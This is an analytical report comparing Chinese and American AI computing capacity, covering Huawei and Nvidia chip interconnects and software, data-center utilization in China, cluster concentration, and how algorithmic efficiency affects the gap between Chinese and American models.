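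### Links between chips

R1's parameters take up about 671 GB in 8-bit form, and an H100 has 80 GB of memory, so storing the parameters alone takes nine chips. Those chips must exchange results for every token. An H100 can send data at 450 GB per second to the other seven chips in its server, but at only 50 GB per second to chips elsewhere. Blackwell chips in Nvidia's NVL72 rack can send 900 GB per second within the rack and 100 GB per second outside it, the same ninefold drop. The main change is that the faster links now connect 72 chips instead of 8.

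Huawei connects even more chips together to compensate for each one being weaker. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, with optical cables between the racks. Any chip can send data to any other at 400 GB per second. The table compares one CloudMatrix system with an NVL72 rack of GB200s, an early Blackwell version. The power figures are SemiAnalysis's estimates from April 2025.

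| | CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| 16-bit speed (petaFLOPS) | 307 | 180 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,229 | 576 |
| HBM stacks | 3,072 | 576 |
| Power (kW) | 559 | 145 |

Huawei's system is 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's on paper and has twice the memory bandwidth, but it draws nearly four times the power. The power estimate is consistent with Epoch AI's work on Horinger, where 1.5 kW per chip would give 576 kW for 384 chips. Electricity is plentiful in China, so the extra power use may be tolerable. The extra memory is harder to supply, because Huawei's system needs more than five times as many HBM stacks as Nvidia's, and HBM limits Huawei's production.

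Huawei's published results for CloudMatrix are good. Zuo and colleagues designed their serving software around the network. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Zuo and colleagues spread the model over 320 dies, with one expert on each. This adds a lot of traffic between chips, but the messages are tiny, so link speed matters less than how quickly a chip can send one message after another.

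They also ran the model in 8-bit integers, and accuracy stayed comparable to DeepSeek's own service on 16 benchmarks. Their figure of 1.29 tokens per second for each trillion operations implies that the 910C has a peak of about 1,500 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, or 0.76 of an H100. Cottier and Bye used this disputed conversion rate for Horinger, and the test suggests that it is fair for running models. The test is weaker support for using the rate for training, which is usually more sensitive to the loss of precision.

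The paper's comparison makes Huawei look better than it should, though, because Zuo and colleagues used published results for the H100 and H800, which Nvidia had already replaced. The best result in SemiAnalysis's test of a Blackwell rack was 9,228 tokens per second per chip, nearly five times the 1,943 that Zuo and colleagues reported for Huawei's. If every chip generated text, the CloudMatrix system would produce about 746,000 tokens per second and the Nvidia rack about 664,000. The test conditions probably differed, so the ranking could easily reverse in a fair test. But a rough tie, with CloudMatrix using four times the power, is about what the specifications suggest.

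Later systems will be harder to judge. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in late 2026, connects 8,192 chips in a hierarchy of 64-chip racks, 1,024-chip pods and a final layer of switches. Huawei quotes 1 TB per second per chip, but this is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network. Data for a distant chip passes through shared links that may be congested, and Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published the figures needed to estimate the congestion.

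Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, gives a peak speed of 120 exaFLOPS for a Huawei cluster of 15,488 chips. That is 7.7 petaFLOPS per chip, nearly eight times the 8-bit speed of a 950DT, so the figure almost certainly counts 4-bit operations. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, explain that Huawei's updated designs favor such low-precision formats. Dividing 120 exaFLOPS by the H100's 8-bit speed would give about 61,000 H100e, probably at least double the right number.

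### The Inference Performance Index

In November 2026 Epoch AI published an alternative to the H100-equivalent for inference. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li 2026) models how fast a chip can serve AI agents, based on its arithmetic speed, memory and links to other chips. The workload is the same for every chip, and the unit is the capacity of one Nvidia GB300, a late Blackwell version.

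Holding the workload constant matters because a chip's speed depends heavily on how many people are using it. MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks, published two results in November for Nvidia's Vera Rubin system. With 1,536 requests at once, the system generated 48,929 tokens per second, or 32 for each user, after a wait that could exceed nine seconds. With five requests, it generated 804 tokens per second, or 161 for each user, with almost no wait. Huawei faced the same tradeoff between total output and speed for each user. When Zuo and colleagues raised the minimum speed for each user from 20 to 67 tokens per second, the output of each chip fell from 1,943 to 538 tokens per second.

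On Li's index, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), but measured by 8-bit arithmetic it has only 2.5 times the capacity. Part of the difference comes from the network. A GB300 in a 72-chip rack scores about 1.9 times as high as a B300 in a group of eight, although the two chips have the same silicon. Dividing 25 by 2.5 and then by 1.9 leaves a factor of about five, which presumably comes mostly from larger and faster memory.

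A separate test supports these modeled results. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, replays recordings of real coding agents on a system and finds how many it can run at once while meeting speed targets. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that a GB300 ran 57.5 agents and an H200 ran 1.4. The GB300 ran 41 times as many agents with only about 2.5 times the arithmetic speed. However, speed targets can understate what older chips can do. An H200 that just misses the target with two agents gets credit for only one, even if customers would accept slightly slower service.

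Li then combined the index with Epoch AI's sales data in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that the world's capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold while its 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold. So each unit of computing power could do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

China gets less of this gain because it has few of the newest Nvidia systems. Suppose that half the computing power outside China is in GB300s, which have ten times the index capacity of H100s per unit of arithmetic, and that the rest performs like H100s, as does everything in China. A country with 10% of the world's computing power would then have

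10 ÷ (10 + 45 + 450) ≈ 2%

of its capacity for running agents. This is too harsh on China, which has H20s and some smuggled Blackwells. But by this measure the American lead is much larger than the H100e totals suggest, and it grows as American companies replace their older chips.

### CUDA and CANN

The software that connects an AI model to the hardware supplies a fast routine for each mathematical operation, splits the model over many chips, and schedules the traffic between them so that the processors keep working while data is on the way. Nvidia's version is called CUDA, and Huawei's, first released in 2018, is called CANN. Epoch AI considers CANN far less mature than CUDA, and thinks this makes Huawei's Ascend chips fall further short of their rated speeds than Nvidia's chips do.

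No single number describes the software gap between Nvidia and Huawei well. Software affects the performance of Nvidia's own chips so much that the comparison depends on which Nvidia setup an analyst chooses. In SemiAnalysis's test of a Blackwell rack, the performance of two serving programs differed by a factor of nearly five, and Epoch AI thinks the choice of program can change performance by more than a factor of ten. If Huawei's best engineers compare their system with an ordinary Nvidia installation, their system may outperform it even if Huawei's software is no better.

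Gains can also come from avoiding repeated work. WEKA, a storage company, and Nebius, a cloud company, ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro for eight hours on a server with eight B300s and 512 active coding sessions. When the server could keep old KV caches only in its HBM, 60% of its prompt processing went to recomputing results from earlier in the session. Adding a shared pool of solid-state drives for the caches let the same chips produce 3.7 times as many tokens. WEKA sells such storage, so the test was probably favorable, but it suggests that a country short of HBM could make up part of the shortage with ordinary drives.

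Huawei's CANN software could improve quickly. Nvidia's software is good partly because leading AI companies keep finding its weak points and Nvidia keeps fixing them. Huawei may now get the same kind of help, because export controls push Chinese companies toward Ascend and scarce chips give them a reason to tune their code closely to the hardware. Epoch AI thinks this process has barely started, and that Chinese companies still choose Nvidia when they can get it. Shilov reported that demand led Huawei to put off selling abroad, but this is poor evidence that Chinese companies prefer Ascend, since most of them cannot legally choose freely.

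### Training on Ascend chips

Training is a harder test of software than inference. A company can run a finished model on many separate groups of chips, and if one group fails, the others keep running. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in sync for weeks, and one failure can stop them all. While training Llama 3 on Nvidia hardware with mature software, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours.

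The best-known attempt to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips was DeepSeek's R2, and it failed. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. The account comes from 2025 press reports, not from either company, and doesn't show whether the chips, the links between them or the software caused the failure.

Huawei's own researchers did complete a training run on Ascend chips. Their model, Pangu Ultra MoE, has 718 billion parameters, slightly more than DeepSeek's R1, and Huawei said its performance was comparable. The run reached 30% of the chips' peak speed, compared with about 40% for Llama 3. Some of that gap may come from the type of model, because mixture-of-experts models like Pangu need more communication than dense models like Llama 3. Before training, the researchers used simulations to choose a model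 design that suited the Ascend. DeepSeek was probably trying to move a design and code base it had built for Nvidia chips, which is harder.

The Pangu run was small by the standards of leading American companies. Even at 0.81 H100e per chip, 6,000 Ascends amount to fewer than 5,000 H100e, less than a third of what Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024. Link problems and failures get worse as runs grow, so success at this size doesn't show that Huawei could manage a run ten times larger.

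DeepSeek's V4 models followed in 2026. A finished model is a file of parameters, and with suitable software it can run on Nvidia's or Huawei's chips, whichever ones trained it. The WEKA and Nebius test shows that V4-Pro runs well on Nvidia's B300s, and a similar test on Ascends would show that Huawei's inference software works, but neither would show which chips trained the model.

### How much to discount Chinese chips

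The R2 failure, the immaturity of CANN and Chinese companies' preference for Nvidia support the view that software sharply reduces the value of Chinese chips. But even a large discount changes the national total only moderately, because domestic chips make up 904,000 of ChinaTalk's 2,845,000 H100e and nearly all the others are Nvidia chips that run CUDA. If Chinese chips deliver a share of their peak performance three quarters as large as Nvidia chips do, as the two training figures suggest, the total falls by 8%. If the share is half as large, it falls by 16%.

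The discount matters more for some uses. If Chinese companies cannot rely on domestic chips for large training runs, they have at most 1.9 million H100e for that purpose, and more than half of this is in other countries. The discount would also matter more if Washington cut off rentals and stopped the smuggling, because Chinese companies would then depend on Ascends for nearly all their growth in computing power.

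On the other view, companies can recover much of the loss by designing models for the hardware they have. Huawei did this with Pangu, while the serving system for R1 did the reverse and fitted the software to the model. The newest example is M4, a model from the Chinese AI company MiniMax. Downing (2026), in *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*, reports the company's claim that M4 generates 1,589 tokens per second per chip on the Ascend 950DT, as fast as rival models on the GB300. M4 keeps part of its KV cache on solid-state drives to get around the shortage of HBM.

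The claim is physically possible. At 4 TB/s, a 950DT can read about 2.5 GB for each of those tokens, and a GB300, with twice the bandwidth, can read 5 GB. For the claim to hold, M4 would have to read about half as much data per token as its rivals. That would be an achievement by MiniMax's model designers but little evidence of the chip's quality, because M4 might well run twice as fast on a GB300. Epoch AI makes the same point about methods that reduce the need for memory bandwidth, which would ease Nvidia's shortage as well as Huawei's.

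Redesigning models to need less memory may not close the gap if American companies adopt the same designs. They have less reason to, because they have more memory, so Chinese companies could keep some advantage in models that need little of it. So far, the evidence for this comes mainly from the companies that built the systems. An independent test of one model on both an Ascend system and a GB300 rack, at the same speed per user, would show how much of the difference comes from the hardware and its software. Artificial Analysis already has a suitable method for such a test.

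## Idle chips and scattered chips

A national count of AI chips includes idle chips. It also combines chips that belong to different companies, sit in hundreds of buildings and do different jobs. Idleness and scattering both reduce what a country can do with its chips at one time, but how much each matters depends on whether the country is training a model or running one.

### Empty racks, unrented chips and idle time

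When people say that a data center has low utilization, they may mean any of three losses:

- Empty racks: the building is finished, but nobody has installed servers.
- Unrented capacity: the servers are there, but no customer has taken them.
- Idle time: a customer has the chips, but they are waiting for work.

Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, proposed a separate rate for each of these, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*. *中国算力过剩是个伪命题*, from the Chinese news site 观察者网 (2026), lists five meanings of the word, including the share of capacity that brings in revenue.

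An estimate based on a building's power or cooling has to subtract empty racks, as Epoch AI did at Horinger by assuming that 76% of racks were in use. A count of chips sold, such as ChinaTalk's 1.8 million H100e inside China, needs no such adjustment because empty racks contain no chips.

### Data centers built with local-government money

According to EMARKETER's *From boom to bust*, Chinese local governments, state-backed firms and property speculators launched over 500 AI data centers in 2023 and 2024, of which over 150 were operating. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review reported that up to 80% of China's newly built computing resources were unused. The magazine interviewed contractors, project managers and a server company executive, but the 80% came from Chinese news outlets, as AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) notes. It is an upper figure and covers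 only new facilities. 观察者网 traces how a JPMorgan report later applied it to all Chinese data centers, including ordinary ones.

A Reuters investigation, which Malay Mail (2025) republished in July, put utilization at around 20 to 30%, based on four unnamed sources. Its evidence of overbuilding is firmer because Reuters reviewed procurement documents. State investment in these centers rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024, and cancelled projects rose from 11 in 2023 to over 100 in the next 18 months.

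The best figures for empty racks come from the Beijing Information and Telecommunication Association, which found that three western clusters (Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei) were using 34–41% of their racks (cited in Hanso 2025, *More Than Meets the AI*). The government's target for 2023 was 60%. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* describes this target as a 60% increase rather than a 60% utilization rate.

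Local officials had reasons to build anyway. In *全国500座智算中心*, the commentator 赛格大道 (2026) argues that their superiors judge them on money invested, racks installed and petaFLOPS, while companies care about the hourly cost of using a chip. The same article describes a new hall for 100,000 Chinese-made chips with less than 20% of its racks filled.

The most quoted newer figure is 36.8%. CAICT, a government research academy, found that Chinese AI centers supplied about 3.8 billion chip-hours in 2025 and that customers used 1.4 billion. Economic Daily (2026), in *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破*, concludes that over 60% of the country's AI computing power is idle. The figure cannot support such a broad claim, because the supply it describes is too small:

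3.8 billion ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 434,000 chips running all year

ChinaTalk's figures imply about 4.8 million chips inside China. If just half of them had been installed throughout 2025, they would have supplied 21 billion chip-hours. CAICT's figure therefore covers less than a fifth of the chips, probably those in centers that rent to outside customers.

A second popular figure is 30%. *警惕算力泡沫* (科技四少, 2026) attributes it to Zhang Jin, a manager at Tencent's cloud business, who calculated that chips run at 0.6 of the speed they should and are 0.5 loaded, which gives 30%. The paper treats the 30% and the 36.8% as confirming each other, but Zhang's figure includes slow running and CAICT's counts only hours. If Zhang's 0.6 and CAICT's 36.8% were both right for the same centers, those centers would deliver about 22% of their rated computing power. Tencent also competes with many of the centers Zhang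 was criticizing.

The biggest companies, by contrast, report a shortage of computing power. Alibaba's chief executive said that almost no card in its cloud servers was idle, and Economic Daily reports that one leading model company stopped taking new subscribers because it had nearly run out of computing power. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, finds that advanced capacity is scarce while part of the lower and middle tiers goes unused. 郭 (2026), in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”*, a commentary by a Shanghai economist, writes that centers with Nvidia or Huawei chips are full, while most of those with lesser brands stand idle.

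If so, the idle chips are mostly weak ones, and they make up a smaller share of China's H100e than of its chip count. Some could also come back into use. Economic Daily mentions a project whose utilization stayed low until the chipmaker's engineers tuned its software, after which it passed 80%.

### Booked chips in Shenzhen

Shenzhen opened the second phase of a cluster of about 14,000 Ascend 910Cs on March 26, 2026. DIGITIMES's *Shenzhen launches China's first full-stack domestic 14,000P AI cluster*, from April, gives the whole cluster a utilization rate of 92%. It also reports that customers had taken all of the first phase and that nearly 50 companies, universities and institutes had signed up for the second. The second phase provides 11,000 of the cluster's 14,000 petaFLOPS, so if the first phase was full, an overall rate of 92% implies about 90% for the second. It is believable that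 customers had signed for that much capacity within weeks of its opening, but not that they were already using it.

A customer can book chips all year and use them for a small part of it. ChinaTalk's demand estimate implies that training chips do 27% of the work they could do in a year. It assumes 55% for chips that serve users, because demand falls at night and companies keep spare capacity for busy periods. Under those assumptions, a cluster that is 92% booked would be 25% to 51% busy. Customers may accept this when chips are scarce, because a company that gives up its booking may not get the chips back.

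Even "busy" can mean little. Nvidia's standard monitoring tool reports a chip as in use whenever any program is running on it, however slowly.

### The same discounts for American chips

郭 contrasts China's 36.8% with North America, where only about 1% of data-center space is vacant and customers have leased 95% of what is under construction. These figures measure different kinds of loss, because a low vacancy rate shows that companies have leased the space but not whether they have filled it with servers or kept them working. The 1% should instead be compared with China's vacancy rate, which Everlyn and colleagues also describe as high. They say it is high because the industry first built for small tenants, and that new AI data centers fill remarkably fast.

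An illustrative chain puts the three losses together:

0.76 (racks filled) × 0.70 (time in use) × 0.40 (share of peak speed) ≈ 21%

The table sets figures for the two countries beside each step.

| Step | Chain | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks filled | 76% | 34–41% in three western clusters; over 70% in large AI clusters (郭) | about 99% of space leased |
| Time in use | 70% | 25–40% for servers in large AI clusters (郭) | 60–80% of full power (Epoch AI, for large sites generally) |
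| Speed while running | 40% | 30% (Huawei's Pangu training) | 38–43% (Meta's Llama 3 training) |

Replacing 76% with 99% raises the result for American capacity to 28%, so most of the 79% discount on China applies to the United States as well. 郭's 25–40% may already account for chips running slowly. If so, multiplying it by 30% would count that loss twice.

For chips already sold, the first step drops out and the comparison depends on time in use. Suppose that chips in China work 37% of the time and chips elsewhere 70%. China has 1.8 million of the world's 20 million H100e, so its share of the computing power at work would be

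(1.8 × 0.37) ÷ (1.8 × 0.37 + 18.2 × 0.70) ≈ 5%

instead of 9%. This is close to a worst case, because the 37% probably leaves out the clusters that Alibaba and its rivals keep full.

### One laboratory or the whole country

CSIS argues, "National compute totals are not what matter; concentrated capabilities are." In this view, China does not need as many chips as the United States if it can gather enough for one laboratory to match the leading American ones. CSIS judged that China could already match the largest American training clusters, which it put at about 100,000 chips, and might keep up as they grew to 300,000–500,000 and eventually a million.

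The first part holds up, but the American clusters are now much larger. Colossus 2 alone has 1.1 million H100e. The table shows what share of the computing power in China a cluster of each size would need.

| Cluster (H100e) | Share of China's 1.8 million |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6% |
| 300,000 | 17% |
| 500,000 | 28% |
| 1,112,000 (Colossus 2) | 62% |

All the Nvidia and AMD chips inside China, legal and smuggled, come to about 915,000 H100e, which is less than Colossus 2. To match it, China would have to combine all of those chips with several hundred thousand Ascends. The largest Chinese sites that Epoch AI has found are at most a ninth the size of Colossus 2. Ulanqab has 123,000 H100e, and Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 104,000 when its next building opens. Shenzhen's cluster has about 10,600.

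The American figure needs a discount too, because three companies share Colossus 2.

The rest of China's chips are widely spread. The official total for June 2026 averages about 4,400 H100s for each of the roughly 500 AI centers then in use, and the typical center must be smaller because a few are so large. Ownership is also spread out. By 郭's figures, the three state telecom companies have 28% of the market, public cloud companies 25% and specialist providers 22%, and local state platforms hold most of the remainder. ByteDance has a fifth of data-center capacity. If it had the same share of the AI chips, it would have 360,000 H100e, enough for one very large cluster, but only if it stopped using them for anything else.

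Stopping the chips would be expensive because most of them are running finished models. 郭 puts training at only 25% of China's AI computing power, and ChinaTalk's demand estimate implies 23%.

This weakens the CSIS argument for some purposes. Running a model for millions of users doesn't require a single giant site. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) says that pre-training a large model takes a cluster of 10,000 high-end chips, but a center with around 100 petaFLOPS can run one. About 125 Ascend 910Cs provide that much computing power. The national total is therefore a fairly good guide to how many people or AI agents a country can serve, but a poor guide to who can train the best model.

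The two uses also support each other. Several Chinese companies publish their models' parameters, so one well-supplied laboratory can train a model that hundreds of small centers then run. CSIS is right that the laboratory comes first, but its model would have far fewer users without the scattered chips.

### Pooling computing power

China has been trying to connect its data centers since 2022, when it launched the Eastern Data, Western Compute program to build eight hubs and ten clusters, many of them in western regions with cheap power. In 2025 the industry ministry was working with the three state telecom companies on a platform to sell unused capacity, according to the Reuters investigation. A CAICT engineer gave 2028 as the target for connecting public computing power nationwide under common standards. By September 2026 about 70 transmission links ran between hubs and major regions,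 and officials had approved 17 regional connection points, according to Xinhua. 郭 counts 578 pools of computing power on the network, in all 31 provinces.

CSIS compares this network to an electrical grid and treats it as part of a plan to assemble clusters of over 100,000 chips. But the network mainly sends each job to a center that has room for it, and doesn't combine centers into one larger cluster. It could reduce idle time, though. If it raised use of the 434,000 chips in CAICT's figure from 37% to 70%, that would be like adding about 200,000 chips running at 70%, or roughly a seventh of what Huawei expects to ship in 2026.

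Several things stand in the way:

- Centers use different chips, and 郭 reports that efficiency drops sharply when operators join unlike ones.
- Capacity is in the wrong place. Western China has 33% of the AI computing power but 11% of the demand, by 郭's figures, while the east has 56% and 74%.
- Long lines are expensive. Hanso gives about 160,000 yuan a month for a private line of 1 gigabit per second, and says this can be 75% of the cost of some tasks.
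- Owners have no trusted way to measure and pay for work that one does for another, according to Economic Daily.

Network delay is a smaller problem than officials suggest, at least for chatbots. 郭 cites delays of up to 100 milliseconds between some regions and Shanghai, against a goal of 5 milliseconds. A person waiting several seconds for an answer would not notice another tenth of a second, but an agent that calls a model a hundred times in a row would lose ten seconds, and the delay would be far too long for a self-driving car. Some of the delay comes from poor routes. Hanso describes data from Qingyang going west to Lanzhou before turning southeast toward Xi'an and the coast.

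### Training across distant sites

Linking centers for training is much harder, because of the amount of data they must exchange. In the usual method, groups of chips each work on different text and then combine their corrections to the model before taking the next step. The corrections are as large as the model. For Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE, with 718 billion parameters at two bytes each, sending them once takes

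718 × 10⁹ × 2 × 8 ÷ line speed

or 3.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, 19 minutes at 10 and about two minutes at 100. A training step on a large cluster takes seconds. The chips would spend nearly all their time waiting.

To get around this, each site can train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their copies. If a step takes ten seconds and the sites combine every 500 steps, they exchange data every 83 minutes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line could handle. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the combined model may learn less from the same amount of computing. Mixed hardware also lowers efficiency, because a site full of H800s finishes its steps before a site full of older Ascends, and either the faster site waits or the model has to use out-of-date updates.

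CSIS says that China is reportedly already training models across several data centers, and that doing so would require breakthroughs in handling such late corrections. It doesn't name the models or the sites, or say how many chips they use, so this is weak evidence that the method works at the scale of the largest American runs. Given the choice, a Chinese company would probably still train in one building, even one in Malaysia, and use the scattered centers to run the trained model.

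## Algorithmic efficiency and what models reveal about compute

Two companies can run the same number of identical chips for the same time and get models of very different quality, because one has better training methods. Researchers describe this difference as algorithmic efficiency, or how little computation a company needs to reach a given level of performance. A method that reaches the same result with half as many operations is twice as efficient. Efficiency is the last factor between a count of chips and what they achieve:

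E = N × P × u × t × a

N is the number of chips, P is the peak speed of one chip, u is utilization (here, the share of peak speed the chips reach during the run), t is the length of the run, and a is algorithmic efficiency relative to an older method. The product of the first four is the training compute, the number of operations the chips perform. E is the number of operations the older method would have needed to produce an equally good model.

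Outsiders can rarely observe algorithmic efficiency, a, so they can't predict how good a company's next model will be just from knowing that it has 50,000 chips. They also can't work out from a good model how many chips were used to make it, since a tenfold error in a produces a tenfold error in the estimated number of chips, N. American analysts made a similar mistake in 1959, when they took continued Soviet missile tests as a sign of a large deployment.

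### DeepSeek-V3

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model close in quality to the best American ones. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained it on 2,048 Nvidia H800s in 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens of text took 2.664 million of those hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the whole run cost $5.576 million.

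The hours are believable. At the usual six operations per token for each of the 37 billion parameters in use, pre-training took

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

In the 2.664 million hours DeepSeek reported, H800s running at their peak 16-bit speed could do about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Training the model therefore required 35% of that peak, or 17% of the chips' 8-bit peak, which is the better comparison if DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in 8 bits. Meta reached 38–43% with Llama 3. If DeepSeek had left out most of its hours, the reported hours would imply an impossibly high utilization. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to predict a similar total of 2.5 million hours. Both checks rely on DeepSeek for the number of tokens, though anyone can confirm the model's size by downloading it.

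The $5.6 million is much less than the cost of developing V3. DeepSeek excluded its earlier research and experiments and priced the chips as rentals. Buying 2,048 H800s would have cost about $65 million at the prices Epoch AI assumes. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that the final run may be a fifth or less of the computing used to develop a leading model. At exactly a fifth, V3 would have taken about 14 million chip-hours, which 2,048 chips could supply in a little over nine months.

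In early 2025 many people concluded that DeepSeek must have had far more chips than it had disclosed. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said it had about 50,000 H100s. SemiAnalysis also arrived at about 50,000, but it was counting the whole H100 family, including H800s and H20s. It thought that about 10,000 were H800s and 10,000 were H100s. If the rest were H20s, the total was

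10,000 + 10,000 + 30,000 × 0.15 = 24,500 H100e

or half of what Wang's number implies. Neither figure conflicts with the 2,048, because a company can own many chips and use a few of them for one run. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss took 2.1 million H100-hours, according to a table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). About 2,000 chips could do that in six weeks, and it would be absurd to conclude that OpenAI owned only 2,000 chips.

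V3's quality is therefore no evidence for the figure of 50,000 chips. The suspicion probably came from comparing V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that the Llama model performed about as well as V3 or worse and took 30.84 million H100-hours to train. That is 11 times as many hours as V3 took. An analyst who knew that V3's training run lasted 57 days, and assumed that DeepSeek needed as many hours as Meta, would have inferred about 22,700 chips.

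Nearly all of the difference comes from the design of the two models. Both companies trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, but Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3. Meta released its model only five months before DeepSeek released V3, so two models of about the same age and quality can differ in training compute by a factor of ten.

The best later evidence about DeepSeek's chips is a leaked transcript, circulated in July 2026, of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, answering investors' questions. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allotted roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series, or around 10,000 H100e if these were B300s. The figure doesn't settle the argument about 2024, because it concerns a different year and leaves out the company's Nvidia chips, which Cunningham thinks DeepSeek still reserves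 for its most important training.

Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, said in June 2026 that it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators. Cunningham estimates that the run took three times as many operations as V3 but about 15 times as many chip-days, because the chips were weaker and lost more time. LongCat ranked below the leading models of its day, while V3 had come close to the leading models of its own day with a twenty-fifth as many chips.

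### How fast methods improve

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. They began by placing 179 models on a single capability scale, using 1,324 scores on 38 tests. Any one test is soon too easy for new models, but enough models had taken several tests to link old and new ones. They then assumed that

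C = k × ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, and b stands for the quality of the methods. The constant k shows how much extra capability a company gets from extra compute alone. To find it, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods. Three generations of Llama gave an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability shrank each year by a factor of

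e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result is sensitive to k. Using only the Llama 2 models gives an improvement of fourfold a year, and using only Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. The full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. A 2024 study also led by Ho, cited in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), estimated the rate at about threefold.

This pace can be compared with a shortage of chips. The American share of the world's AI computing power is seven to eight times the Chinese share, going by Epoch AI's import data. If methods improve sixfold a year, the time they take to make up an eightfold deficit is

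ln 8 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.16 years

or about 14 months. A company with an eighth of the hardware could then do what the better-equipped one had done 14 months earlier. At threefold a year it would take 23 months, and at twentyfold about 8.

Efficiency and hardware are partly linked, although the calculation treats them as separate. Davidson (2026) writes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In a hypothetical example, the mixture-of-experts design saves 10% on a tiny run but makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A company with few chips would gain less from the same method.

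### The lag between Chinese and American models

Chinese models trail American ones by less than 14 months. In October 2026 the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its score matched that of the best closed models six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) puts American models "at least several months" ahead. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim expected the gap to close altogether in 2025.

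The cybersecurity figure covers only one skill, and it could overstate or understate the national lag. The real lag is shorter if Chinese companies are keeping their best models private, as Anthropic thinks they increasingly do. American companies also show some models only to selected partners at first, which makes the lag longer.

Part of the difference between 14 months and six or seven is that the two numbers answer different questions. The 14 months is how long a company with a fixed number of chips needs to reach the point where the leader started. Neither side's hardware stands still. Suppose instead that both countries use the same methods, that both add chips at the same rate, and that China always has an eighth as many. With the estimates from Ho and colleagues, the shortage of chips costs

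0.168 × ln 8 ≈ 0.35

units of capability. The leading models gain about 0.55 units a year, so China would be 0.35 ÷ 0.55 of a year behind, or about 7.6 months.

That is close to the measured lag, but the match is partly luck. Using k from Llama 3.1 alone gives about five months, and using k from Llama 2 gives about nine. The calculation also assumes that the best laboratory in each country uses the same share of the national stock, but a single run can use very little of that stock, as V3's did.

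The leader may also be speeding up. OpenAI has published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any later training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. General measures of capability haven't accelerated as much, so this probably overstates how fast the leader is improving.

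Chinese companies don't have to discover every improvement themselves, because methods spread through papers and published models. They can also train on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale, and attributes their closeness to American models to talent, distillation and loopholes in the export controls. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and wants tighter controls, so it has reasons to stress the last two. But if it is even partly right about distillation, some of the compute behind a good Chinese model was used by an American company, which would make the model still weaker evidence of chips in China. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for much the same reason.

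### Errors in estimates of training compute

Most AI companies keep their training compute secret, so outsiders estimate it, and the estimates can be badly wrong even for American companies. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high.

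A run of 10²⁶ operations would need only a small share of China's chips. An H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit peak would take about 70 million hours, so 32,500 of them could finish in 90 days. That is less than 2% of the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates are inside China. The word "most" still allows for a few larger models.

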